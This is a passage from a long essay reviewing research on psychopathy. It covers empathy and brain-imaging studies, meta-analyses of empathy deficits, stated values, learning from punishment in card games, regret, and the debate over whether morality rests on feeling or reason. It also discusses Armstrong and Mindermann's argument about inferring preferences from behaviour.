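Decety's group also found that when the high scorers imagined other people in pain, they had more activity than the low scorers in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect a reward. The researchers suggest that some psychopathic people may enjoy the thought of others' pain. But the ventral striatum also helps control goal-directed behaviour, so we can't tell from activity there whether a man is enjoying himself. The correlation between this activity and Factor 1 was 0.21, and the researchers did not report asking the men how they felt about the pictures.

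### Noticing without staying interested

Psychopathic people might fail to respond to distress because they do not notice it, or because they notice it and soon lose interest. Electrodes on the scalp can help tell these explanations apart because they record changes in brain activity within thousandths of a second. After someone sees a picture of an injury, an early wave appears within about 0.2 seconds and a later one between about 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes the early responses as automatic sharing of emotion and the late ones as a more controlled evaluation.

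Decety and two colleagues reported in 2015 that psychopathic people had a normal early response to others' pain but a much weaker late one. Maibom takes this to mean that they notice suffering but have limited interest in it. She adds that people seem to have some conscious control over the late response.

The brains of psychopathic people respond more weakly to a photograph late in the first second after it appears. That fits the idea of someone who sees another person's distress and does not care, but it doesn't show whether they would also lose interest in a friend who cried for an hour. The weak late response could also have another cause, such as boredom after fifty photographs of strangers' fingers.

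If inattention were the whole explanation, drawing people's attention to harm should make their responses normal. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*. They showed 88 prisoners scenes of people hurting or helping each other. In the first half, the men had to say whether the scene took place indoors, and in the second half, whether the act was wrong. The more psychopathic men answered both questions as accurately as the others.

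Their brain activity was unusual in both halves. When asked about wrongness, men with higher psychopathy scores had weaker responses to harm in the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex, so attending to the harm had not made their responses normal. But the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold, and asking someone to judge an act is different from asking them to feel for its victim.

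These findings may not hold for women. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that, in a large sample of female prisoners, psychopathy scores did not predict how strongly any brain region responded to others' pain, though they did predict how activity in different regions varied together.

### Ability and tendency

Keysers and Gazzola draw a general distinction between being able to empathise and tending to do it. A man who learned French at school may be able to speak it well but do so only when a teacher asks him a question. If we listened to him only at home, we would think he knew no French.

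*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy: all you have to do is ask* points out that researchers studying psychopathy have usually shown people pictures and recorded whatever reactions occurred. Such experiments show that psychopathic people do not respond normally, but not that they are unable to do so.

Some evidence for the distinction comes from behaviour as well as from scans. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites an experiment by Drayton and colleagues, who had prisoners report how many dots they could see in a picture that also contained a human figure. Most people are slower when the figure would see a different number, even though the figure is irrelevant. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less, but could deliberately take the figure's point of view when the task required it.

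The distinction does not explain callousness on its own. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence of the same pattern in autism, where responses to other people's experiences are unusual when people simply watch but can be fairly normal when they are told to empathise. Many autistic people care a great deal when they learn that someone is hurt, so a weak spontaneous response is not enough to make a person callous.

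The psychologists Groat and Shane argue that psychopathic people often respond less to other people's feelings because they are less motivated to, and that they would respond more if they had a good enough reason. Motivation also affects how ordinary people respond. They judge others' feelings more accurately when researchers pay them for correct answers, and they tend to copy the expressions of people they want to be friendly with.

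Paying people for correct answers could help test whether psychopathic men recognize emotions less well because they are less motivated. Suppose they name 70% of emotions correctly and other men 80%. If a generous reward brought both groups to 85%, the original gap would have been due to motivation. If it brought them to 75% and 85%, the psychopathic men would probably be less able as well. There are hints that they are less able. When 94 imprisoned men had to work out what a person with a covered face was feeling, those with higher psychopathy scores made more mistakes about fear, happiness and sadness, even though identifying the emotion was their only task. But they may also have tried less hard.

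The motivational account can easily become uninformative. Most people are motivated by concern for a crying child, so we learn very little from being told that a man is unmoved because he isn't motivated to be moved. The account is informative only if it includes what would motivate him. A man who empathises for money, or to charm a woman he plans to rob, has the ability to empathise but lacks the concern that ordinarily leads people to use it.

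Researchers do not know how often psychopathic people empathise without being asked. The University of Groningen (2013) says more research is needed to find out whether they can switch empathy on and off to suit the situation. In Meffert's experiment, an experimenter told participants when to start empathising. Someone who can empathise when asked might never think of doing it on his own, even when it would help him deceive people.

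### How large is the deficit?

On average, psychopaths are probably not unusually good at reading other people's feelings, although many writers believe that they excel at this but cannot share the feelings they read. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. Among 7,463 participants, those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse, with a correlation of -0.126. In a group of 200 people, about 46 of the 100 with more psychopathic traits would do better than the typical participant, compared with about 54 of the other 100.

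A gap that small could hardly explain serious cruelty. It is also less certain in the settings that matter most, since in studies done only in prisons, secure institutions and psychiatric hospitals, the average correlation was -0.107 and the true value could plausibly be zero. But that average did not differ reliably from the one for people in the community, so we can't conclude that the deficit disappears among offenders.

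In 2025 Larsen, McLaren, Griffiths and Jalava published a broader and more sceptical review, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises. They found 66 studies that tested empathy or emotion recognition in a total of 5,711 people assessed with a version of Hare's checklist. Of the 1,672 results in these studies, 1,490 (89%) were null. The reviewers concluded that there was little evidence that people with high scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy.

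They counted results because they did not think they could average them. More than a third of the studies left out statistics needed to calculate an average, and more than a fifth of the results were not reported at all. About half the data in a meta-analysis would have been missing or estimated from incomplete information.

Counting null results can mislead when studies are small. Song and colleagues calculated that the typical study in their collection had about a 22% chance of detecting the average effect they found, so most such studies would miss the effect even if it were real. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. The table shows how many significant results we would expect if every study had been that size, for different true correlations between psychopathy and test performance.

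| True correlation | Expected share of significant results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.08 | 11% |
| 0.126 | 21% |
| 0.30 | 81% |

The reviewers found 11%, which is more than chance alone would produce but about what we would expect from a tiny real effect. Selective reporting could also account for the excess. Larsen and his colleagues had reason to suspect this, because 89% of the results in high-powered studies were null, compared with 81% in low-powered ones, and high-powered studies should detect a real deficit more often. Either way, the count is hard to reconcile with a large deficit on most of these tests.

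Those who think psychopathy involves an empathy deficit can reply that these are the wrong tests. Asking people to name the emotion in a photograph measures an ability, and a questionnaire measures what people say about themselves. If psychopathic people can empathise but seldom do, we should expect many null results on tests that tell them to attend to someone's feelings. A test of what they do unprompted might give a different result. Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*, reports on a study of face-to-face meetings in which people with more psychopathic traits seemed to share their partner's emotions less, even when they could identify those emotions accurately.

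Defenders can also argue that total psychopathy scores hide opposite effects. In *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015) scanned healthy men's brains while the men saw other people in pain. Emotional and interpersonal psychopathic traits were associated with weaker responses, and impulsive and antisocial traits with stronger ones. The introduction to *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* likewise links problems with empathy mainly to callousness, not to psychopathy as a whole.

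These replies are reasonable, but they give up most of the popular claim that psychopaths as such cannot feel for others. The remaining claim would be that some callous people respond less than most when nobody asks them to respond. The reviewers' warning would also still apply. A court should not treat a high checklist score as proof that a defendant is incapable of empathy, because clinicians had already judged many of the high scorers to lack empathy and the tests mostly failed to confirm it.

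### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If concern for others varies from person to person, some people should have an unusually large amount of it. The American psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied people who donated a kidney to a stranger. They underwent surgery to help someone else, which is better evidence of concern than describing oneself as kind on a questionnaire.

In 2014 Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 20 similar people who had not, while they looked at faces, including frightened ones. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly to the frightened faces. People with stronger responses were also better at recognising fear. Other researchers had reported a smaller and less responsive amygdala in psychopathy, so Marsh's group saw the donors as the opposite of psychopaths.

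Later work from the same laboratory has mostly extended this finding instead of repeating it. In 2018 the researchers compared how 25 donors and 27 other people responded to feeling pain and to watching a stranger feel it. The anterior insula responded more similarly to the two kinds of pain in donors than in the other group. Yet donors do not generally describe themselves as more empathic than other people do. Questionnaires alone would miss this difference, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires from prisoners.

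The evidence that psychopaths' amygdalas differ from the norm in the opposite way to donors' is weaker than the evidence about donors. Most published comparisons of the amygdala's structure in psychopathy found no significant difference, and studies of its activity conflict. The donors may have an unusual amygdala, but that doesn't place them at the opposite end of a scale from psychopaths unless psychopaths reliably have the reverse. The groups also differ in many other ways. Most psychopathic research subjects are impulsive men in prison, while donors must pass medical and psychological screening before surgery. A difference between the groups could reflect fearfulness, self-control or drug use as easily as concern for others.

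A single scale may also be the wrong way to describe caring. In another experiment, Marsh's group had people choose between keeping money and sharing it with someone. Most people shared less as the other person became more distant, from a close friend to a near-stranger. The amount the donors shared fell much more slowly.

Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, most people's concern is 95 for their own child, 50 for a colleague and 10 for a stranger. A donor's might be 95, 65 and 50. She doesn't love her child any more than other parents do, but she cares more about colleagues and strangers. One callous man might score 30, 15 and 3, with less concern for everyone. Another might score 95, 10 and 0, because he is devoted to his family and indifferent to everybody else. Averaging each man's scores into a single measure of caring would hide the most important difference between them.

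The idea that donors and psychopathic people differ along one dimension is attractive but still a guess. To test it, researchers would have to compare both groups with ordinary people on the same measures, and separate how much people care from whom they care about. A common scale would be a good explanation if spontaneous responses to a stranger's distress rose steadily from callous people through ordinary people to donors, and predicted how much each person would give up to help.

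### A fixed part, a setting or a choice

If psychopathic people simply lacked the ability to share others' feelings, no instruction could make them respond as other people do. Meffert's results suggest that instruction can do this, if they hold up in larger samples. But these results are not evidence that psychopathic people feel concern, because a person can share someone's pain without wishing them well. The prisoners in Radecki's study did report some concern, though less on average, but a questionnaire cannot measure how much of it was real.

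Concern for others seems to be adjustable. How strongly people respond to others differs from one person to the next, and in the same person it changes with instructions, rewards and who is suffering. But people can't necessarily increase their concern at will. Most people cannot make themselves care about a stranger as much as their own child, however sincerely they try. We also don't know whether a prisoner's brief increase in response during a brain scan, on an experimenter's instructions, would last after the scan.

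Maibom raises the possibility that psychopaths can empathise perfectly well but often choose not to. She thinks ordinary people do the same when suffering on television becomes too much for them. But a viewer who changes the channel has usually begun to feel something and wants it to stop. A psychopath may never have begun to feel anything, in which case he did not choose in the same sense.

Choosing to empathise requires a reason. Most people do it because someone is suffering and they already care enough to pay attention. A person who doesn't care needs another reason, such as money, curiosity or an experimenter's request. He may really be choosing not to empathise, but that choice can't explain why he cares so little, because it depends on how much he cared to begin with.

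An experiment could connect these questions by measuring help as well as brain activity. Researchers could ask psychopathic people to share the feelings of someone receiving painful shocks, confirm that their brain responses had become normal, and then let them privately give up some of their own money to spare that person another shock. If they gave as much as other people did, their lack of concern would mostly come from not engaging with others' feelings. If they kept the money even though they felt the person's pain, they would lack something besides shared feeling that concern requires.

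## What do people with psychopathy want, and how well do they pursue it?

People who care little about others may still want many things. Cleckley's patients tended to ruin their own plans, which may mean that they planned badly or that they wanted something observers hadn't thought of. To find out which, psychologists have asked people with psychopathic traits what they value and watched them play games for money.

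### Stated values

Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divided personal values into ten kinds: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, security and tradition. Universalism is concern for everyone's welfare, and benevolence is concern for the people one knows. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and competing ones opposite. Power and achievement ("self-enhancement") are opposite universalism and benevolence ("self-transcendence"). Self-direction and stimulation ("openness to change") are opposite conformity, security and tradition ("conservation").

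*Values and the Dark Side* (Petrov, Lim and Fillon, 2026) combined 34 studies of how these values relate to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. People who scored higher on any of the three traits gave more weight to self-enhancement and openness to change, and less to self-transcendence and conservation. *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the link with low self-transcendence was twice as strong for psychopathy as for narcissism. The researchers suggest that narcissistic people don't care about others' welfare, while psychopathic people may dislike considering it.

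A stronger negative correlation isn't evidence of dislike, though, because researchers who use Schwartz's lists often subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. The resulting scores measure how important a value is to someone relative to their other values, not how important it is overall. Two men might both rate benevolence at 5 out of 7. If the first rates his other values at 3 on average and the second rates his at 6, the second will appear to care less about the people he knows.

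Glenn, Efferson and colleagues (2017), in *Values, Goals, and Motivations Associated with Psychopathy*, asked what psychopathic people want, since most researchers had studied only what they lack. Among 3,521 online respondents, those with more psychopathic traits cared more about pleasure, power, financial success and possessions, but not necessarily about personal achievement. Kajonius, Persson and Jonason, in *Hedonism, achievement, and power*, found similar results in 385 Swedes and Americans. Someone with these priorities might want to run a department but care little about doing the job well.

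Glenn and her colleagues also found that people with more psychopathic traits were more concerned with their position relative to others than with how much they had. Such a person might rather earn $50,000 among neighbours who earn $25,000 than earn $100,000 among neighbours who earn $200,000.

Most people want pleasure, money and status, so people with psychopathy differ here in how much they value them. More surprisingly, *Basic Values and the Dark Triad Traits* found that among 937 people in America, Brazil and Hungary, those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to physical survival. If that is also true of offenders, some of their recklessness may not be a mistake, because someone who cares less about staying alive has less reason to drive carefully.

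Psychopathic people generally want what others want, but cruelty may be an exception. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) asked 505 people how much they enjoyed various kinds of social contact. People with more psychopathic traits tended to report more enjoyment of being cruel to people or using them (a correlation of 0.70) and less enjoyment of being kind and fair (-0.45). Enjoyment of admiration and of socialising in groups was almost uncorrelated with total psychopathy scores. The researchers describe an "inverted" pattern in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not.

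The correlations do not show that psychopathic people prefer cruelty to kindness. Someone who rates his enjoyment of cruelty at 3 out of 7 and of kindness at 5 could be among the most psychopathic people in an online sample, yet he still enjoys kindness more. The two questionnaires also overlap, because one measures callousness and manipulation and the other measures how much people enjoy them.

These answers come mostly from the general public, and nearly all are ratings on a scale. In *It's What Matters to Me*, Warman (2024) instead interviewed fifteen young adults, using questions adapted from Schwartz's survey and a screening version of Hare's checklist, and found that their values varied a good deal. We don't know whether a prisoner who scores 35 on the full checklist has the same priorities as a somewhat callous member of the public.

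### Playing on when the odds turn

In Newman's card game, the number of winning cards in each set of ten falls from ten to zero. If each win earns a point and each loss takes one away, a player who stops after the set with five winning cards is 30 points ahead. A player who turns over all 110 cards has 55 wins and 55 losses, and ends with zero points. Psychopathic adults, and children with psychopathic tendencies, often keep playing too long. According to the book by Blair and his colleagues excerpted in *Notes on Psychopathy*, some of them lose everything they had won.

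Newman's group also tried a version in which players saw a running record of their results and had to wait five seconds before choosing again. In this version, the psychopathic men stopped about as early as the other prisoners. Without the wait and the record, they seem to have kept playing because they had got used to winning, and they noticed the change in their luck only when they had to pause and could see their results. If they had kept playing because they did not mind losing, a short wait should not have made them stop sooner.

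The five-second wait may also have worked by making a fast game dull, so that someone playing for excitement might give up. The running record could have helped even without the wait. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopathic people are simply indifferent to losing money.

Other experiments test passive avoidance, in which a person learns to withhold an action because it brings punishment. In 1986 Newman and David Kosson showed prisoners a series of numbers. Pressing a button when certain numbers appeared earned ten cents, and pressing it for others lost ten cents. The psychopathic men pressed for the losing numbers more often than the other prisoners did. In a second version, the men could only lose money, either by pressing for a bad number or by failing to press for a good one. Here the psychopathic men did as well as the rest, so they could learn from punishment,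 at least when they were not also pursuing a reward.

The kind of punishment matters too. In 1970 Frank Schmauk compared electric shocks, disapproval and the loss of money. Psychopathic men learned poorly to avoid shocks and disapproval, but learned to avoid losing money about as well as other men. On the face of it, they could learn normally but did not much care about being shocked or told off. That suggests unusual values, whereas the effect of the forced pause suggests a failure to act on ordinary ones.

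### Fear or attention

The older explanation of such results is that psychopathic people feel little fear. David Lykken supported it in 1957 with a maze in which some wrong turns gave an electric shock. Psychopathic people with low anxiety learned the route but were worse than others at avoiding the shocks, as we would expect if they had little fear of being shocked.

Newman thought the problem was attention. In his view, a psychopathic man pursuing a goal misses information he isn't focusing on, including signs of danger, and can feel fear only if he notices the threat. In 2010 Newman's group tested this by telling prisoners that they might receive a shock after letters of a certain colour. Psychopathic prisoners had a normal startle response to a sudden noise when the task required them to attend to the colour, but a weaker response than other prisoners when it required them to attend to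 something else about the letters.

Narrow attention also explains some results that a fear deficit would not predict, because the tasks involve nothing to fear. In Stroop tasks, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and most are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. *Notes on Psychopathy* quotes studies in which psychopathic people were no more distracted than others by irrelevant information, and in some cases less. Psychopathic people also perform normally on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players must work out a rule and drop it when it changes. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) find this task hard. So psychopathy does not seem to involve a general failure of self-control.

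Those who favour the low-fear account can reply that danger normally grabs people's attention whatever they are doing, as when a snake on the path interrupts a conversation. If a sign of danger does not interrupt a psychopathic man, that may be what fearlessness is. The two accounts are then hard to tell apart, and they differ mainly over what happens once he has noticed the danger. Maibom cites evidence that psychopathic people respond normally to pictures of attacking snakes, sharks' jaws and pointed guns, which suggests that a direct threat can frighten them.

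The attention account also has problems. Maibom notes that psychopathic people have trouble unlearning a simple link between an action and a reward, even though nothing about the link is peripheral to the task. A 2015 meta-analysis by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between psychopathy and the kind of error Newman's theory predicts, along with signs of selective publication. Narrow attention may be part of psychopathy without explaining most of it.

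### Reward and regret

People might also keep playing because the next win attracts them too strongly. In 2010 Joshua Buckholtz and his colleagues gave volunteers amphetamine and measured how much dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, it released in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to rewards. Volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine, and their nucleus accumbens also responded more strongly when they expected to win money. The emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy did not predict either result, so the findings may apply to impulsive people in general, many of whom are not callous.

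In 2017 a team led by Jay Hosking, which also included Buckholtz, scanned 49 prisoners while they chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. In the more psychopathic men, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose more steeply with how much they valued the money offered. It was also less closely coordinated with activity in the ventromedial frontal cortex, which is thought to restrain it. Men with weaker coordination between the two regions had more convictions. The team interpreted these results as a sign of poor regulation, but a man who simply wanted money more would presumably also have a stronger neural response to it.

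Foulkes and colleagues had 110 people respond as quickly as they could for rewards shown as a pound sign or as Facebook's "Like" symbol. People with more manipulative traits were comparatively faster for the "Like", although the researchers had expected psychopathic people to find money more rewarding and social approval less so. The researchers speculate that manipulative people value admiration because admirers are easier to use.

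Regret is a better test of whether psychopathic people care about bad outcomes. In a 2016 study by Arielle Baskin-Sommers, Allison Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz, participants chose between two wheels of fortune, saw what they had won or lost, and then saw what the other wheel would have paid. Most people feel worse when the other wheel would have paid more, and they learn to avoid choices they might regret. People with high psychopathy scores reported at least as much regret as others, but they did not take possible regret into account when choosing. Those who took it into account less had been in prison more often.

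Oddly, these people said they disliked the outcome but went on risking it, even though regret should have given them a reason to avoid it. This fits with the finding that psychopathic players stop sooner when they have to wait. In both cases, they seem to mind losing but fail to think of it in time. The evidence of regret comes from their own reports, although they had little to gain by faking it.

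### Sharing money

People with psychopathic traits cooperate and help less in experiments, as Foulkes and colleagues note, but this doesn't always make them richer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would therefore accept $2 out of $10, but many people refuse, apparently because they find the offer insulting.

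In 2010 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues found that low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners refused unfair offers more often than other prisoners did, and gave less when they could divide money however they liked. But the same year, Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira reported that students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept unfair offers.

A prisoner who turns down $2 is acting against his interests if he wants money, but his choice makes sense if he mainly wants not to be worse off than the other man. Refusing leaves them both with nothing, while accepting would leave him $6 behind. Glenn's finding about relative position makes this motive a real possibility. But Koenigs's group found that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex behaved the same way. Their refusals are usually attributed to poor control of anger, which would explain the prisoners' refusals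 equally well.

### Their own futures

Cleckley's last criterion was a "failure to follow any life plan". On average, psychopathic people seem to do rather badly by their own standards. They say they want money and status, yet *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse at their jobs. Low intelligence is probably not the reason. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which combined 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole, though people with more Factor 2 traits scored slightly lower.

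Crime may sometimes be a person's best way to get what he wants. Blair and his colleagues point out that someone with money or education has many ways to get sex, money or respect, while someone without them has few. Most people with few options still rule out robbery because the idea repels them. A man who doesn't feel that repulsion may sensibly choose robbery to get the ordinary things he wants. This would not explain one of Hare's stories, in which a man who had forgotten his wallet on the way to a party battered a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer, even though going home for the wallet would have been easier.

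The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks such behaviour shows that psychopaths do not really grasp what ends are or what reasons ends give people. On this view, having an end involves more than feeling an urge. A woman who intends to become a nurse has a reason to study tonight even if she would rather go out, and a reason to be troubled if she keeps going out instead. If a man says he will become a lawyer but never studies and is not troubled by this, it is doubtful that becoming a lawyer was ever his end.

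Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti replied in 2016 that the experiments on learning do not show that psychopaths are bad at reasoning from ends to means. A card player who fails to notice that his luck has turned falsely believes that playing will win him money, and given that belief, he is right to play. His reasoning would be at fault only if he knew that the next card would probably lose, wanted above all to keep his money, and played anyway. The men's improvement after a forced five-second pause supports this reply, because time to think should not help someone who cannot treat an end as a reason.

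Their reply explains behavior in the laboratory better than the course of a whole life, because a person who has been in prison six times doesn't need five seconds to notice it. Kennett's claim could still be too sweeping, since many small failures of attention might add up to a ruined life even for someone who understands what an end is.

*Empathy and Psychopaths' Inability to Grieve* (Cholbi, 2023) offers another explanation of why psychopathic people neglect their futures. It starts from the observation that they do not seem to mourn. Cholbi argues that not caring about the person who died doesn't explain this, because grief is about what the survivor has lost. People grieve for relatives they believe are happy in heaven, and a woman whose husband left on a one-way space mission would grieve even though he was alive and well. A callous man with a devoted mother could therefore grieve for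 the support he lost when she died, even if he felt nothing for her.

If a psychopathic man doesn't grieve, Cholbi thinks it is because his own past and future mean little to him. Psychopathic people live in the present and treat their future selves much as they treat strangers. Most people think of themselves as someone's son or friend, an identity that lasts many years and that a death can damage. A man who cares only about this week has no such identity to damage. On this view, he neglects both other people and his own future because he engages only with his present self.

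The evidence that psychopathic people cannot grieve is thin. Cholbi admits that few researchers have studied the question systematically, and relies on clinicians' reports and a magazine interview with an anonymous woman. One of the reports, from Cleckley, describes a young man who felt no sorrow for his mother after he blew up the plane she was on. Because he killed her himself, his case is weak evidence of how psychopathic people respond when a parent dies of something like cancer.

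The values research also suggests that people with psychopathic traits have some interest in the future. Wealth and power take time to acquire, so someone with no interest in the future would have little reason to want them. People with these traits might name these goals without caring enough to work for them, as Cholbi's account requires, or they might care but lose sight of the goals whenever something more immediate turns up, as the attention account predicts.

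### Unusual values or poor planning

Suppose a prisoner is still playing Newman's game when only three cards in ten win. If losing a point matters to him as much as winning one, he loses an average of 0.4 points per card (0.3 minus 0.7) and is playing badly. But if a loss matters only 0.4 times as much as a win, each card is worth an average of 0.02 points to him (0.3 minus 0.28), and he is right to continue.

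A third column in the table below allows for a different explanation. A player might mind losses as much as anyone but judge his chances by all the cards he has seen so far, including the good early ones.

| Wins in this set of ten | Average value of a card if losses count fully | Average value if losses count 0.4 | Share of all cards so far that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 4 | -0.20 | 0.16 | 70% |
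| 3 | -0.40 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 2 | -0.60 | -0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | -0.80 | -0.26 | 55% |
| 0 | -1.00 | -0.40 | 50% |

The player who goes by his overall record never sees his share of wins fall below half, so he never finds a reason to stop. When three cards in ten win, both he and the player who hardly minds losing are still playing. The first has ordinary values but judges the odds poorly, while the second judges them well and has unusual values. When only two in ten win, the second player should stop and the first should continue. But if someone plays on at that point, we can always suppose that he minds losses even less. If he counts a loss as a tenth of a win, playing is still worthwhile when one card in ten wins.

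Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither observing more of a person's behaviour nor choosing the simplest explanation of it is enough to determine what they want. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then a pair of *p* and *R* fits when *p*(*R*) = π.

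For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would turn those values into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit anyone's behaviour. The card player might want nothing and have a planner that produces his behaviour whatever he wants. He might be perfectly rational and want only to do what he does in each situation. Or he might want never to do what he does, and always choose the worst action by his own standards. These explanations are absurd, but no observation of his behaviour could rule them out.

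Preferring simple explanations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour. The three absurd ones contain that and only a few lines more, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation has to state what he wants and exactly how he goes wrong, which probably takes a longer program. This last step is a conjecture, which they support by arguing that human judgments of rationality are varied and complicated.

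They did prove that reversing a sensible explanation of someone's behavior leaves it about equally simple. A man who wants money and pursues it imperfectly would behave identically to someone who wants to be rid of money and is bad at that in the opposite way. A program describing the reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a peculiar one could be designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest.

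In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these from observation alone. Cleckley relied on such assumptions about what a person could hope to gain when he said that his patients gained little from their crimes. His assumptions were reasonable, but we can't take them for granted when asking whether psychopaths have unusual values.

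Observing a person's brain can help us infer what they want, but this also requires assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who seems very confident. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could see that she worked out her chances from the cards alone, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would have to know which events in her brain represented the cards and which represented winning. Brain scans of psychopathic people raise the same difficulty. Hosking's team had to assume that activity in the nucleus accumbens reflected how much a man valued the money.

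The forced pause is useful evidence because we assume that waiting five seconds affects how well people think but not what they want. Researchers could also print the odds of winning on every card. If a psychopathic player then stopped as early as anyone else, he had probably misjudged his chances before. If he could state the odds correctly and still kept playing when his chance of winning was three in ten, either he cared little about losing or he enjoyed turning over cards.

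To choose between those two, the researchers could offer him single bets with stated odds and work out from his choices how much a loss matters to him. Suppose a loss matters 0.4 times as much as an equal gain. They could then predict that he would quit the card game when his chance of winning fell to two in ten. If he did, unusual values would be the better explanation. If he played to the end, they would have to consider whether he liked the game itself or failed to act on what he knew. The prediction assumes that he minds losses as much in the card game as in the single bets, which is plausible for most people but less certain for someone whose response to punishment seems to change when a reward is available.

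## Does morality depend on feeling or on reason?

A man who feels little at other people's distress and also manages his own life badly might do wrong because of either fault. Sentimentalists blame the missing feeling, and rationalists blame poor reasoning. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) traces the dispute to David Hume, who thought sympathy alone could be the foundation of morals, and Immanuel Kant, who thought morality comes from reason. Kant's test of an action was whether we could will that everyone act on the same principle. Borrowing money on a promise you mean to break fails the test, because if everyone did that, nobody would lend on a promise.

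### The sentimentalist argument

Psychopathy seems to favour Hume. The argument runs as follows:

1. People with psychopathy reason about as well as other people.
2. They feel unusually little when others are in distress.
3. They fail at morality.
4. The lack of feeling is the best explanation of the failure.
5. So morality depends on feeling.

Each of the first four steps has some evidence on its side and some against it.

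| Step | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal reasoning | Ordinary intelligence; normal results on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes | Gambling on after their luck has turned; ruining their own plans |
| 2. Little feeling | Less sweating and weaker startle at the sight of distress | Nearly normal brain responses when asked to empathise; mostly null results on tests of empathy |
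| 3. Moral failure | Crimes; less weight given to harm | Ordinary sorting of right from wrong; small average differences in judgment |
| 4. Feeling explains the failure | People whom threats would not frighten find it more acceptable to threaten others | Impulsivity and narrow attention could explain it too |

Step 3 can mean two things. If failing at morality means behaving badly, the step is close to true by definition, because raters identify psychopaths partly by their misconduct. The argument then shows at most that feeling helps people behave well, which a rationalist can accept. If failing at morality means being unable to tell right from wrong, the conclusion is more interesting, but the evidence is poor. Sackris points out that only six of the psychopathic patients in Blair's 1995 experiment failed to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions in the usual way, and says that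 every later attempt to repeat the result has failed.

### What feeling might contribute

Sentimentalists also disagree about what feeling does. Blair started from the observation that a dog will usually stop attacking a rival that bares its throat. He suggested that people have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, which makes an attacker draw back at signs of distress. Suppose a girl hits her brother and he cries. The crying gives her an unpleasant jolt, and after enough such episodes, so does the thought of hitting him. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so the thought of it stays neutral. She comes to treat hitting, but not talking, as wrong in itself. On this theory, she can learn the difference without working out what her brother is thinking, but a child whose mechanism was broken would never learn it.

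The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks this leaves something out. An earthquake causes far more distress than a slap, but nobody thinks the earthquake did wrong. In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, he describes Blair as holding that an account of moral judgment does not need rules. Nichols thinks it needs both rules against harming people and a feeling that gives those rules their special force. In 2002 he reported asking people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, as people usually say about hitting. Disgust seems to have given a rule of etiquette some of the same force. In another paper that year, he argued that psychopaths are a problem for rationalism because they know the rules and reason adequately but lack the feeling.

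Jesse Prinz makes a stronger claim. He holds that thinking stealing is wrong consists in being disposed to feel bad about it, which includes feeling angry at thieves and guilty if you steal yourself. So he says that psychopaths only seem to understand morality. But in 2011 he argued that morality doesn't require empathy. A woman who felt nothing for the victims of a fraud could still judge it wrong through her anger at the man who committed it. His explanation of psychopathy therefore requires psychopathic people to have muted emotions in general, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they respond less to others' distress. They report regret when they lose money, and some reject unfair offers in a way that looks like anger.

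### Faults of reasoning

Rationalists can reject the argument's first step. In 2005 Heidi Maibom argued that psychopathy involves faults of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. The borrower in Kant's example can apply the test only if he keeps in mind both his plan and what would happen if everyone adopted it, which he can't do if he attends only to the money.

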